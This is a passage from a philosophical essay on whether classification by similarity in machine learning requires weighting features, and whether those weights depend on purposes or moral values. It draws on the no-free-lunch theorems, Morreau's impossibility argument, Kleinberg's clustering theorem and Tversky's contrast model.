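As β grows, the shortest program outweighs all the others combined, and the score approaches K(x, y) − K(x). Apart from a small error, this equals K(y|x), and the larger of the scores for the two directions is the unnormalized information distance E.

As β approaches zero, programs of every length count almost equally. There are so many long programs that their total weight is infinite, so Imafuku leaves out those that exceed the shortest by more than a fixed amount. The score then grows without limit, and he argues that this outweighs the differences in complexity and makes all objects indistinguishable. The scores of different pairs can still grow at different rates, so this tie is less strict than the one produced by ignoring program length.

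The formula supports the claim that some weighting is needed, since the distinctions between objects come from favouring some programs over others, but it doesn't determine the value of β. The choice of machine also matters more when longer programs count as well as the shortest one, because the score then depends on how many different programs generate a class, and that number can vary between machines by more than a constant. Imafuku accepts this and compares the machine to a measuring device.

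### When every labelling is equally likely

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out the argument that simplicity deserves its weight because it leads to better predictions. According to Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Schaffer (1994) and Wolpert (1996) both proved that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

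The proof in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) represents a classification problem as a function that gives every possible case a label. With two yes-or-no features, there are four possible ducks. If a learner has seen the labels of three, exactly two functions fit them, and they give the fourth duck opposite labels. If all functions are equally likely, the three known labels don't help predict the fourth duck's label. The same holds for any number of unseen cases. With L possible labels, every learner is wrong about unseen cases (L − 1)/L of the time on average, which is half the time for two labels and nine times out of ten for the ten digits.

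A classifier that uses metres therefore does exactly as well as one that uses centimetres, averaged over all the ways the clothes shop's new customers could buy trousers. Lattimore and Hutter credit Watanabe with a less formal discussion of such results in 1969, in the book that also contains the ugly duckling theorem. That theorem treats all classes equally, just as these results treat all labellings equally. Both support the claim that some weighting is needed, as does a later proof that no program can recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data without an inductive bias.

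The usual reply is that real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. Almost all long strings of labels are incompressible. At most about one in 500,000, for example, can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels are also incompressible by using trained neural networks as compressors. They added the size of the compressed network to the number of bits needed to correct its predictions, and compared the total with the size of a plain list of the labels. For most of the datasets they tested, the total was far smaller, so the labels could hardly have been random.

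They also found that networks favour simple patterns well outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks built for computer vision. The networks generalized from the tables even though the tables had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 was exponentially more likely to produce number sequences with short descriptions than sequences with long ones, and even language models with random, untrained settings favoured simple sequences.

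It is less clear how much a preference for simplicity guarantees. Lattimore and Hutter proved that if simpler problems are more likely, in a precise sense, some learner does better than chance. But they call this result "extremely weak", and their proof uses only the possibility that every case has the same label. They also give an example in which preferring simplicity leads to errors. Take the 16 strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111, and label each by its first bit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, all labeled zero, the simplest rule that fits is probably "always zero", which is wrong about the other eight. If coin tosses decide which strings the learner sees, the learner will very likely find the right rule.

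The reply to the no-free-lunch theorems doesn't remove the need for an inductive bias, but it weakens the argument that the bias must depend on the user's purpose. If one preference for simplicity works for clicks, flight delays and photographs, users may not need a different weighting for each purpose. But someone had already chosen what to predict in each of these datasets, and the labels reflect that choice. Once the labels are fixed, which weighting predicts them best is a factual question.

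The proofs are relevant to value-dependence only because they leave out how bad each mistake is. They count all mistakes equally, but a missed tumour may be worse than a false alarm. Lattimore and Hutter mention that mistakes can differ in this way, but exclude such differences from their analysis.

### Combining respects into overall similarity

Philosophers have often assumed that some things are more alike overall than others, apart from any prediction or purpose. David Lewis used overall similarity between possible worlds to explain when a sentence such as "if the match had been struck, it would have lit" is true. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, argues that there is no good way to combine similarities in several respects into one overall ranking. He adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, replacing voters with respects such as height and weight.

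Counting respects as votes is not a reliable way to rank things by overall similarity. Suppose we compare three people, Alfie, Bozo and Coco, with you in three respects. From most to least like you, the order is Alfie, Bozo, Coco in the first respect; Bozo, Coco, Alfie in the second; and Coco, Alfie, Bozo in the third. Alfie beats Bozo in two of the three respects, Bozo beats Coco in two, and Coco beats Alfie in two, so nobody is most like you.

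Morreau proves that every other method fails too, if it has to satisfy these conditions:

- **Ordering.** Any two candidates are comparable overall, and if b is at least as similar to you as a, and c at least as similar as b, then c is at least as similar as a.
- **Dominance.** A candidate who is at least as similar to you as another in every respect is at least as similar overall.
- **Supervenience.** Which of two candidates is more similar overall depends only on which of them is more similar in each respect.
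- **Range.** The method works for any combination of rankings, with three or more candidates.

Any method that satisfies all four conditions has a dictator, a single respect that overrides the others. If one candidate is more similar to you than another in that respect, the first is at least as similar to you overall, however much it differs from you in everything else. The proof works by moving one candidate, b, up the rankings.

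1. If b is first or last in every respect, b must be first or last overall, possibly tied. Otherwise some candidate a would be above b overall and some c below. We could then move c above a in every respect without changing how either compares with b. By supervenience a would still be above b, and b above c. But by dominance c would have to be at least as high as a.
2. Put b last in every respect, so that b is last overall. Then move b from last to first in one respect after another. When b is first in every respect, b is first overall, so there must be one respect, d, at which b jumps from last to first.
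3. Take any two candidates, and suppose that g is more similar to you than a in respect d. Rank b between them in d, first in the respects that came before d and last in those that came after. Then b compares with a as it did just after the jump, so b is at least as high as a. It compares with g as it did just before the jump, so g is at least as high as b. Therefore g is at least as high as a, whatever the other respects.

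Euclidean distance has no dictator, so it must violate one of the conditions, and it violates supervenience. Suppose C is closer to A in height, but B is closer to A in body weight. Euclidean distance decides which is closer overall by how large the differences are, not just by which is larger in each dimension. This requires a conversion rate between metres and kilograms.

Morreau considers whether amounts of similarity could replace rankings. He shows that they don't help if similarity in each respect has an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero, as temperature in Celsius does. Changing the unit and zero can turn any two unequal values into any other two in the same order, so from comparing two candidates in one respect we again learn only which is more similar. He considers this assumption important and thinks any further investigation should start with it.

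The assumption seems too strong for differences between recorded features, because two people of the same height have a difference of exactly zero in any unit. Since these differences have a true zero, we could multiply them instead of adding their squares. The distance is then 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 between A and B, and 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 between A and C. Measuring height in centimetres multiplies both distances by 100, so C remains nearest to A, and neither feature is a dictator. But two people of the same height now have a distance of zero, even if one weighs twice as much as the other. We also still have to choose a weighting, because cubing the differences in body weight before multiplying makes B the nearest.

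Another option is to accept a dictator, as a chemist does when sorting atoms only by their number of protons. If that property really is privileged, this is not a defect. Morreau objects to dictators in theories that are supposed to balance many respects, and the chemist's theory is not supposed to do that.

One could also drop the requirement that any two candidates be comparable. In *A moderate theory of overall resemblance*, Marshall (2024) proposes two necessary conditions for y to be at least as similar to x as z is. First, x and y must share every property in which x and z genuinely resemble each other, such as being cubical. Second, y must be at least as similar to x as z is in every family of properties that comes in degrees. Marshall (2025) argues that such an account makes objective comparisons possible, but that, given how the world is, many and perhaps all things are incomparable.

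In the earlier example, B is more like A than the fourth person is, because B is closer in both height and weight. This holds in any units and for any positive weights given to the two features, so it is a small exception to the claim that comparing objects on several features requires deciding their relative importance. B and C, however, are incomparable, because neither is closer to A on both features. If N features are unrelated and each is equally likely to favour either of two candidates, the probability that one candidate is closer on all of them is 2^(1−N), which is one half for two features and one in 512 for ten. For images with hundreds of pixels this almost never happens, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would have no basis for choosing a neighbour if it relied only on such comparisons.

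Morreau's argument is more about purpose-dependence than values. He doubts that there is any fact about how much closer in temperature a person would have to be to make up for a difference in weight, though he admits that this is a hunch and that physicists did discover an exchange rate between space and time. He allows that people can sometimes make up rates to suit themselves. If somebody rebuilds the car in which James Dean crashed, car enthusiasts and their lawyers may decide how many original parts it needs to count as the same car. He thinks such decisions cannot settle whether you could have been taller than you are. A shop or a pharmacy does not need to settle anything like that, and its purpose can determine the exchange rate.

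Lewis himself accepted a related view, which *Overall similarity, natural properties, and paraphrases* (2014) calls anti-resemblism. On this view, there is no determinate fact, apart from a context, about which things are more similar overall. One of his examples is what Caesar would have done if he had commanded in the Korean War. Caesar would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about the weapons that commanders in Korea knew, but catapults if it is about what Caesar knew.

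### Three conditions on clustering

Even a fixed set of distances does not determine how to divide objects into groups. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no clustering method can satisfy three reasonable-looking conditions at once. By his definition, a clustering method is a rule that takes the distances between all pairs of objects and divides the objects into groups.

- **Scale-invariance.** Multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the groups.
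- **Richness.** Every possible division of the objects is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency.** If objects in the same group move closer together or stay put, and objects in different groups move further apart or stay put, the groups do not change.

The three people are enough to show the conflict. With height in metres, the distances are 1.04 from A to B, 4.00 from A to C and 3.01 from B to C. Suppose a method puts A with B and leaves C alone. Richness requires that some set of distances make the method put all three in separate groups. Suppose it does this when every distance is 10.

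Multiplying the original distances by 10 gives 10.4, 40.0 and 30.1. Scale-invariance requires A to stay with B. But we can also reach these distances from the set in which every distance was 10 by moving people in different groups further apart. Consistency then requires all three to stay separate, and the method cannot return both answers. The argument works for two or more objects, because multiplying by a large enough number always makes every distance bigger than in the set that kept everything separate.

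Any two of the conditions can be met together. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, which starts with every object in its own group and repeatedly joins the two groups with the smallest gap between them. The rule for when to stop determines which condition the method breaks.

| Single linkage stops | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| when a set number of groups remains | Richness |
| when the next gap is longer than a set distance | Scale-invariance |
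| when the next gap is longer than a set fraction of the largest distance | Consistency |

The user has to supply a number in each case. K-means violates richness because the user fixes the number of groups, and Kleinberg showed that it can also violate consistency.

Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman replied in 2008 that the conflict comes from how Kleinberg formulated the conditions, not from clustering itself. They applied similar conditions to quality measures, which score how well a division fits a set of distances. Consistency then requires only that a division's score never get worse when its groups are tightened and moved apart. Another division may improve more and become the best. In the example, keeping all three people separate must not score worse after the distances grow from 10, but putting A with B may then score better.

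One of their measures takes the largest gap one has to cross to get from one member of a group to another through the other members, and divides it by the smallest distance between objects in different groups. Lower scores are better. The measure meets all three revised conditions. Richness here excludes the two trivial divisions, in which all objects share one group or each has its own, but that exclusion alone would not make Kleinberg's original conditions compatible when there are four or more objects.

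With height in metres, the measure scores 1.04/3.01 = 0.35 for putting A with B and 4.00/1.04 = 3.8 for putting A with C, so A belongs with B. With height in centimetres, the scores are 7.3 and 0.14, so A belongs with C. Meeting the conditions does not remove the effect of the units, because scale-invariance covers only changes that multiply all distances by the same factor, and switching to centimetres changes the weight of height relative to other features.

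Kleinberg's theorem concerns the choice between ways of turning distances into groups. Those distances already contain a weighting of features, so the theorem does not bear directly on the claim that features need one. A purpose can guide the choice of grouping method. A shop that stocks exactly three sizes of trousers has a reason to fix the number of groups, and a doctor tracing infections between houses has a reason to fix a maximum distance. Neither the theorem nor the reply contains a premise about what is good or fair.

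## The argument from weighting to values, and the replies

The theorems prove that ranking things by similarity requires unequal weights, but they don't show where the weights come from. One answer is that weights can only come from people's interests, and so every classification rests on a value judgment. The argument for this answer has four premises.

1. To classify things by similarity, one has to give some properties more weight than others.
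2. Neither logic nor data alone determines the weights.
3. What determines them is how important each property is to someone.
4. To find something important is to value it.
5. Therefore, classification by similarity depends on human values.

The ugly duckling theorem establishes the first premise, with small exceptions, and the part of the second premise that concerns logic. The rest of the argument can be disputed.

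### What data alone can decide

Goodman's "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (in French, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020) gives a simple case in which data don't settle what counts as similar. A scientist measures two variables of a material, such as pressure and volume, and the points on the graph lie along a straight line. A new point further along the line would resemble the old ones because one straight line passes through them all, but a new point far from the line would also resemble them because some curve passes through it and all the others. Goodman says he is certain that the future will resemble the past, but he doesn't know in what way.

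In the 1960s and 1970s, a school of biologists called numerical taxonomists hoped to avoid this problem by sorting organisms into groups without any theory, running algorithms on plain measurements. According to *Similarity* (2010), they ended up with too many answers. The groups depended on the choice of principal components, the combined variables into which the taxonomists had condensed their measurements. They also had to decide how similar the members of a group must be. Bacteriologists tended to require 70% similarity, while other biologists chose 90%, 95% or 99%.

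Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, makes the same point about machine learning, arguing that it needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything. Some scientists instead regard machine learning as a way of drawing conclusions from data without any theory.

The second premise therefore holds, but only because of the word "alone". Data combined with a question or a belief about the subject may determine the weights very well.

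### Importance to someone

Goodman considered measuring similarity by the importance of the properties two things share instead of by their number. He thought this was more reasonable, but that importance varies too much with context and interest to support what philosophers want to base on it. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape, size and colour of the suitcases. The pilot cares mostly about their weight, and the passengers care about where the suitcases are going and who owns them. Which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when.

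Another of Goodman's examples has three glasses. The first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two seem most alike because both liquids are colourless, but for Goodman, who is thirsty, the first and third are more alike.

Goodman argues that saying two things are similar is incomplete without specifying in what respect, just as saying that something moves is incomplete without a frame of reference. Unlike a frame of reference, however, the respect makes the word "similar" unnecessary, since "similar in being red" only means that both things are red. Restricting the comparison to a single quality does not always help either. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D above it than to the C an octave higher, but he doubts that this settles which of the two notes it resembles more.

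These examples support the third premise in some cases, but Goodman did not apply it to all of them. Two performances of a Beethoven symphony are performances of the same work if they follow the score, however different they sound. Whether two experiments count as the same experiment depends on the theory under test. He says only of ordinary actions that their classification varies with our aims and interests. Someone who has just swatted a fly and is told to do the same again may need to ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the movement. People write the scores and theories, but a conductor's dislike of a passage doesn't change what the score requires.

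The fourth premise uses "value" in a very broad sense. The pilot cares about weight because an overloaded aircraft flies badly, and a thirsty person wants water. If all such interests count as values, the premise is true, but the conclusion amounts only to purpose-dependence. The premise is false if only moral and political values count, because the pilot can sort suitcases by weight without any opinion about what is fair. The argument seems to establish value-dependence only if "value" changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion.

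In *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity*, Watanabe calls for merging knowledge with "phronetic" evaluation, named after phronesis, the Greek word for practical wisdom. He defines phronesis as decision-making guided by values that depend on the occasion. In his theory, people represent the world with "paradigmatic symbols" that exist before language and carry both information and an estimate of value. For example, a thirsty person's recognition of water would already include an estimate of the water's value.

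Even if this theory is right about minds, it does not make classification moral or political, because values that depend on the occasion include needs such as thirst. Watanabe also holds that science has developed in a practically unique way, without arbitrary choices, and he tries to reconcile this with his relativism. If scientists with different needs on different occasions arrive at much the same classifications, something more stable than those needs must be shaping the weights.

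### Properties that matter whether or not anyone cares

David Lewis proposed a source of weights that does not depend on anyone's interests. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983), he accepts that properties are too abundant to explain resemblance, but holds that an elite minority of them are natural. Sharing a natural property makes things resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, Lewis would call being negatively charged much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

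If Lewis is right, the third premise is false. A property could deserve a large weight even if nobody had ever taken an interest in it, and the weights in an account like Blumson's could be degrees of naturalness.

Lewis accepts a distinction between natural and other properties mainly because it is useful in so many other theories, including those of causation, laws of nature and the meaning of language. He does not try to prove that some properties are natural, but he describes several ways to draw the distinction. One relies on universals, entities that are wholly present in each thing that has them. Another takes it as a basic fact that some classes are natural and others are not. A third defines natural properties in terms of objective resemblance, so naturalness cannot then be used to explain resemblance.

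Other philosophers are unconvinced. The encyclopedia entry *Natural Properties* describes the objection that believers in naturalness project their own concerns and purposes onto the world. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* modifies Lewis's other theories so that they no longer need perfectly natural properties. If the modified theories work as well as the originals, there is less reason to believe in such properties.

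But even if natural properties exist, they are not always the ones to use. Lewis lists "owned by Fred" among the properties that are too artificial to be universals. A baggage system that weighted properties by their naturalness might sort suitcases by mass and ignore their owners, so Fred could get the wrong suitcase. A chemist who sorts atoms by their number of protons wants the natural weighting because she is trying to explain how atoms behave. Naturalness could therefore determine which weights are correct for explanation, but not whether explanation is the purpose of a given classification.

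Many everyday features are natural only to some degree. Lewis doubts that colours are genuine universals, but he allows that properties such as being metallic can be partly natural. For sorting ducks, his theory may rank "white" above "first if and only if white" without giving either an exact weight.

### Weights that predictions correct

Quine (1969) described how people could come to have a useful weighting without choosing it. *Natural Kinds* begins with a puzzle about ravens. Each black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. This claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, should support it too. Quine connects this puzzle and Goodman's "grue" to an innate flair for natural kinds. People treat ravens as a kind, but not non-black things.

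In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine calls the sense of similarity one of our animal endowments. Where it fits nature's regularities well enough to produce successful expectations, he presumes it is a product of natural selection. It changes as a person grows up, and science eventually replaces it with standards of similarity based on scientific hypotheses. Quine describes this as a move from a subjective sense of similarity towards a more objective one.

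Natural selection probably builds an animal's needs into its sense of similarity, but an inherited tendency to notice ripe fruit is not a judgment about what is good or fair. Prediction can also correct such a tendency. Chemists who aren't thirsty still have a reason to group Goodman's water with the dyed water rather than the acid, because a liquid's composition predicts its reactions better than its colour does.

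A program can correct its weights in a similar way. Suppose the clothes shop has four customers on file, B and C from the earlier example and two new ones, D and E. A pharmacy has records of the same four people and gives a low dose of a drug to those who weigh less than 62 kg and a high dose to the others. To compare two weightings, the program hides one person's label, predicts it from the nearest of the other three, and repeats this for each person. Statisticians call this leave-one-out cross-validation.

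| Person | Height | Body weight | Trousers | Dose | Nearest, using metres | Nearest, using centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.90 m | 61 kg | long | low | E | D |
| C | 1.61 m | 64 kg | regular | high | D | E |
| D | 1.88 m | 65 kg | long | high | C | B |
| E | 1.63 m | 60 kg | regular | low | B | C |

The program gets every dose right and every pair of trousers wrong when height is in metres, and the reverse when it is in centimetres. Once the shop has decided to predict trousers, it can tell from its records which weighting is better, and needs no moral reason to prefer it. But the other weighting is better for predicting doses from the same heights and body weights. Successful prediction can therefore determine the weights without any moral value, but only after someone has chosen what to predict.

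Moral values can still enter through the consequences of mistakes. Johnson gives the example, also discussed by Sterkenburg, of a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes in images. People would accept more errors from it if it switched on an office light than if it helped a car avoid collisions. Anyone who accepts a conclusion that might be wrong has to decide how much risk of error is tolerable. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

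Sterkenburg suggests treating fairness requirements, and how bad different errors are, as part of the problem that engineers set for the program. Engineers first decide what counts as success, and only then look for assumptions that achieve it. This distinction is useful, but moral values still affect the weights. Suppose one weighting gives B too high a dose, another gives C too low a dose, and both give everyone else the right dose. The pharmacist has to decide which mistake is worse, and that decision determines the weighting, even though it was made as part of setting the goal.

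A program's success also doesn't show that it has discovered natural properties. Šekrst and Skansi point out in *Machine learning and essentialism* (2022) that when programs learn from labelled examples, people have already made the categories and written them into the labels. A program that recognizes dogs well has found features that predict where people apply the label "dog", which is not evidence for or against dogs having an essence. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that different learners tend to arrive at the same categories, would need a different kind of evidence.

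Programmers can often leave the question open. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) divides philosophical problems into those that artificial intelligence has to solve and those that it has to evade, and places Quine's problem in the second group. A programmer can evade it by fixing a set of labels, at least until somebody asks why those labels were the right ones.

### Groups without labels

Clustering has no labels to predict, so this test cannot be applied directly. Hennig (2018), a statistician, argues in *What are the true clusters?* that which clusters are "true" depends on the context and the researchers' aim. He complains that many papers recommend a method for finding the true clusters without defining them.

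He distinguishes two kinds of aim. Researchers with a realist aim want to discover meaningful structure, such as the boundaries between species. Those with a constructive aim want to split up the data for practical reasons, whether or not the groups differ in any essential way. For example, a company might divide its customers into five groups so that five employees can each look after one, and it may not care that the customers form a continuous range.

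Researchers with a realist aim still have to make decisions. Biologists often define a species by interbreeding, but they rarely have data on which animals interbreed. They usually have genetic data, and in the past they had to rely on measurements of visible traits, so they need to know how interbreeding affects the data they have. For example, populations of the same species that live far apart may be less similar genetically than one would naively expect. K-means is a poor choice because it penalizes large distances within a group, and some species vary a lot or cover a wide area. Biologists' reasons for rejecting it combine a purpose, finding species, with facts about what species are like.

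The same objects can also have more than one real grouping. Hennig observes that the division between men and women is meaningful, but the two may not differ in their answers to an attitude survey. A program that clusters the answers would then find other groups or none, and that result would not be an error.

Hennig is a constructivist: he regards categories as products of human activity and communication. But he denies that people can construct whatever they like. He takes from the philosopher Hasok Chang the idea that reality is whatever is not subject to one's will, and he thinks the idea of natural kinds reflects the real experience that some distinctions seem inescapable. In his view, researchers make clustering scientific by openly stating what they require of a cluster, not by finding the only possible answer. This would prevent anyone from introducing a value covertly, but the stated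 requirements could still depend on values.

The online writers Scott Alexander and Zack Davis disagree about how much freedom people have in drawing category boundaries. Alexander holds that people may draw them for human benefit. For example, a ministry of fisheries could reasonably class whales with fish because people hunt both from boats. Davis holds that a person's values determine which properties to look at, but the world then determines which things cluster together. He argues that you may not care about the colour or hatching order of Watanabe's ducks, but redefining "white" to include the black duck is cheating and won't help you do anything with the ducks.

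Davis could accept the ministry's decision about whales, because whales are close to fish in where they live and how people catch them, the properties that matter to the ministry. The two views differ when the benefit comes from the label itself. Suppose a charity for disabled people classes a borderline applicant as disabled because she badly needs the money. For Alexander, the benefit to her could be a good reason to do so. On Davis's view, people now learn less from the word "disabled" about those it describes, and the charity could have helped her without changing what it means.

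Whichever of them is right about the charity, its decision puts a moral judgment directly into the boundary. If a program learns from the charity's past decisions, the weights that best predict those decisions will reproduce that judgment, even if the programmer wanted only accuracy.

Davis's second step also involves more choice than his summary suggests. Someone who cares about height and body weight still has to choose how much a difference in one counts relative to a difference in the other, and which clustering method to use. These choices matter little when the groups are so far apart that any sensible weights and method would find them, but when the groups overlap, the person has to make them based on the same aims that guided the choice of properties.

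### Values in the choice of theories

Johnson and the philosopher Ravit Dotan argue that non-epistemic values enter machine learning at a more basic level. Their arguments concern any inference that goes beyond the data, so if the arguments succeed, they also apply to the choice of a weighting.

Johnson compares inductive bias in machine learning with what she calls canons of inference in science, such as simplicity and consistency with accepted theories. Defenders of value-free science regard these canons as purely epistemic. Following Longino, Johnson gives two arguments that they are not.

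Johnson's first argument is about how to justify the choice of canons. Consistency with accepted theories can conflict with novelty, a canon that some feminist philosophers prefer because accepted theories have helped to sustain the oppression of women. That reason for choosing novelty is political, but choosing consistency means accepting the status quo, so she concludes that neither choice is purely epistemic.

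Her second argument is that what a canon favours depends on the society where people apply it. The US regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials had ignored average differences in their metabolism. About twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the proper dose, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity in a society that treated men as the standard case.

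In effect, the trials gave sex a weight of zero when judging which patients were alike. The case shows that a social hierarchy can influence a weighting without anyone noticing. But the mistake was a factual one about how long the drug stays in the body. Even a researcher indifferent to equality would have had a reason to give sex some weight if the aim was to predict the effect of a dose. Values help explain why nobody checked for so long, and they give a strong reason to check, but a weighting that includes sex is better because it is more accurate.

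Sterkenburg, in his paper of December 2025, agrees with much of Johnson's conclusion but thinks she reaches it too quickly. One of his replies concerns her claim that justifying canons leads to a regress. This resembles a problem raised by David Hume, who argued that nothing ultimately justifies inferring the future from the past. If Hume was right, epistemic reasons cannot ultimately justify the canons. But moral reasons cannot do so either, he argues, because if they could, they would solve Hume's problem.

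Sterkenburg also argues that people often fill the gap between data and conclusions with ordinary beliefs about the subject. A chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can examine a single sample of a salt and infer the form of all the others. The belief gives chemical composition great weight in judging which samples are alike. The chemist relies on it because she thinks it is true, not because it serves a political end.

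His third reply concerns simplicity. A standard way to train a classifier is to fix a set of possible rules and pick the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. Theorists have proved that if the set is simple enough, and there are enough examples drawn at random from the same source as future cases, the chosen rule will very probably be almost as accurate as the best rule in the set. Someone who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to want simplicity. The proof does not guarantee that any rule in the set is good, and engineers need to know something about the problem to choose a suitable set.

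Sterkenburg finds non-epistemic considerations in practically every real design, and he does not conclude that learning algorithms are free of values. Theorists assume that examples come independently from one source partly because this makes the mathematics easier. The designers of the 1989 digit reader trained it to minimize squared error instead of the number of misread digits, because their training method needs a measure of error that changes smoothly. Mathematical convenience is a non-epistemic reason for these choices, but it isn't a moral or political value. The fact that non-epistemic considerations are inevitable therefore supports value-dependence less than it may seem to.

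Dotan wanted an argument that did not rely on politically sensitive cases. She notes in *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values* (2018) that philosophers often take their examples from fields such as social science and environmental studies, which leaves them open to objections. In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2020), she therefore gives a three-step argument that starts from a no-free-lunch theorem.

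1. Without assumptions about the problem, predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another.
2. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, then need a justification that does not appeal to accuracy, and it is hard to find a purely epistemic one.
3. The natural way to fill the gap is with non-epistemic values.

Sterkenburg accepts that some assumptions are necessary. But he objects that Dotan makes the stronger claim that all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy, which depends on treating all possible problems as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, add that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as driven purely by data. In practice, engineers combine a general rule for learning with assumptions about the particular problem. The rule can be justified relative to those assumptions, which can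 themselves be justified by what people know about the problem.

The third step has a further weakness, which it shares with the third premise of the argument from weighting. If someone's reasons do not determine which hypothesis to choose, it does not follow that values determined the choice. A habit, an evolved instinct, a belief about crystals or the toss of a coin could also have led them to choose one hypothesis over another. Showing that values were responsible requires evidence about the particular case.

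A related dispute is about how to choose between an accurate model and one that people can interpret. Many philosophers hold that only non-epistemic values can settle how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. Buchholz argues against this view for certain settings. For instance, an analyst who wants to understand a disease might prefer the interpretable model for the sake of knowledge alone.

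### The argument that survives

The original argument needs a weaker second premise, and it must not depend on every interest being a moral value. The following version withstands the objections.

1. To classify things by similarity, one almost always has to give some properties more weight than others.
2. Logic does not determine the weights, and data determine them only together with a goal or with assumptions about the subject.
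3. The goal usually depends on what someone wants the classification for.
4. Some goals, and some decisions about which mistakes are worse, need a moral or political justification.
5. Therefore, the right weights usually depend on a purpose, and in some cases they depend on moral or political values.

The word "usually" allows for the views of Lewis and Quine. If the goal is only to find out how the world works, the world may determine the weights, and people with very different interests could agree on them.

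A general argument about weighting cannot show which classifications depend on moral values. A pilot can group suitcases by weight without a moral reason, but an insurer needs one to set premiums by body weight. Anyone who applies individual fairness, the principle that a program should treat similar people similarly, also needs a moral reason, because they first have to decide which differences between people justify treating them differently.

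## Studies of how people judge similarity

Designers often want a similarity measure to agree with people. An image search, for example, works well if it returns pictures that its users would call similar. Researchers have collected large datasets of human similarity judgments to test machine learning models against. But psychologists have found that the importance people give to each property shifts with the wording of the question, the items on display and the occupation of the person answering, so a designer who wants to copy human weights still has to choose which ones. When the items are applicants for a loan or a job, the weights also involve a judgment about fairness.

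### Shared and distinctive features

Psychologists used to treat objects as points in a space and dissimilarity as the distance between them. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, objected that many qualitative features describe a face or a country better than a few dimensions do. If A is the set of features of object a, and B the set of features of object b, his contrast model gives their similarity as

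$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

The first term covers the features that a and b share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and the nonnegative numbers θ, α and β determine how much each term counts. Tversky proved that if someone's ranking of pairs by similarity meets five conditions, some choice of f, θ, α and β will reproduce that ranking. One condition is that adding a shared feature makes two objects more similar, while adding a feature that only one of them has makes them less similar.

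The ugly duckling theorem is not a problem for this model, because Tversky assumed that people extract a few relevant features from everything they know about an object before comparing it with another. That first step gives nearly all properties a weight of zero, and the formula does not explain how people do it.

Tversky also tested whether the features on the list count equally. One group of 48 students rated the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds, while another 40 students listed each vehicle's features, producing 324 in total. When Tversky simply counted shared and distinctive features, the model's scores correlated at 0.72 with the ratings. The correlation rose to 0.87 when he gave more weight to features that more students had mentioned, and to shared features that fewer vehicles had. It reached 0.94 when he derived the weights from the similarity ratings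 themselves, though a model fitted to the ratings would be expected to match them well.

### The direction of a comparison

A metric gives the same distance from a to b as from b to a. People's judgments often differ by direction. "North Korea is like China" sounds more natural than "China is like North Korea", and Tversky explained this by supposing that people attend more to the subject of the sentence, so that α is larger than β. Swapping the two countries then changes the score by

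$$S(a,b)-S(b,a)=(\alpha-\beta)\,[f(B-A)-f(A-B)]$$

Suppose North Korea and China share three equally salient features, and North Korea has one feature of its own while China, which most people know more about, has four. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.4, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 3.2 − 0.2 = −0.4.

Tversky tested the prediction on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries, each pairing a more prominent country with a less prominent one. Of 69 students, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse, and for every pair, most students preferred the statement that likened the less prominent country to the more prominent one. He then gave two groups of 77 students the same pairs in opposite orders and asked them to rate similarity on a 20-point scale. On average, students rated the less prominent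 country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

The effect also appears when people aren't asked for an opinion. In another experiment, 32 people saw two block letters flash up one after the other and pressed a key to say whether they were the same. One letter in each pair was a fixed standard. People mistook the two for the same letter 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

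Euclidean distance and cosine similarity are symmetric, so they cannot reproduce asymmetric similarity judgments. This hardly matters for many uses, and Tversky called symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts.

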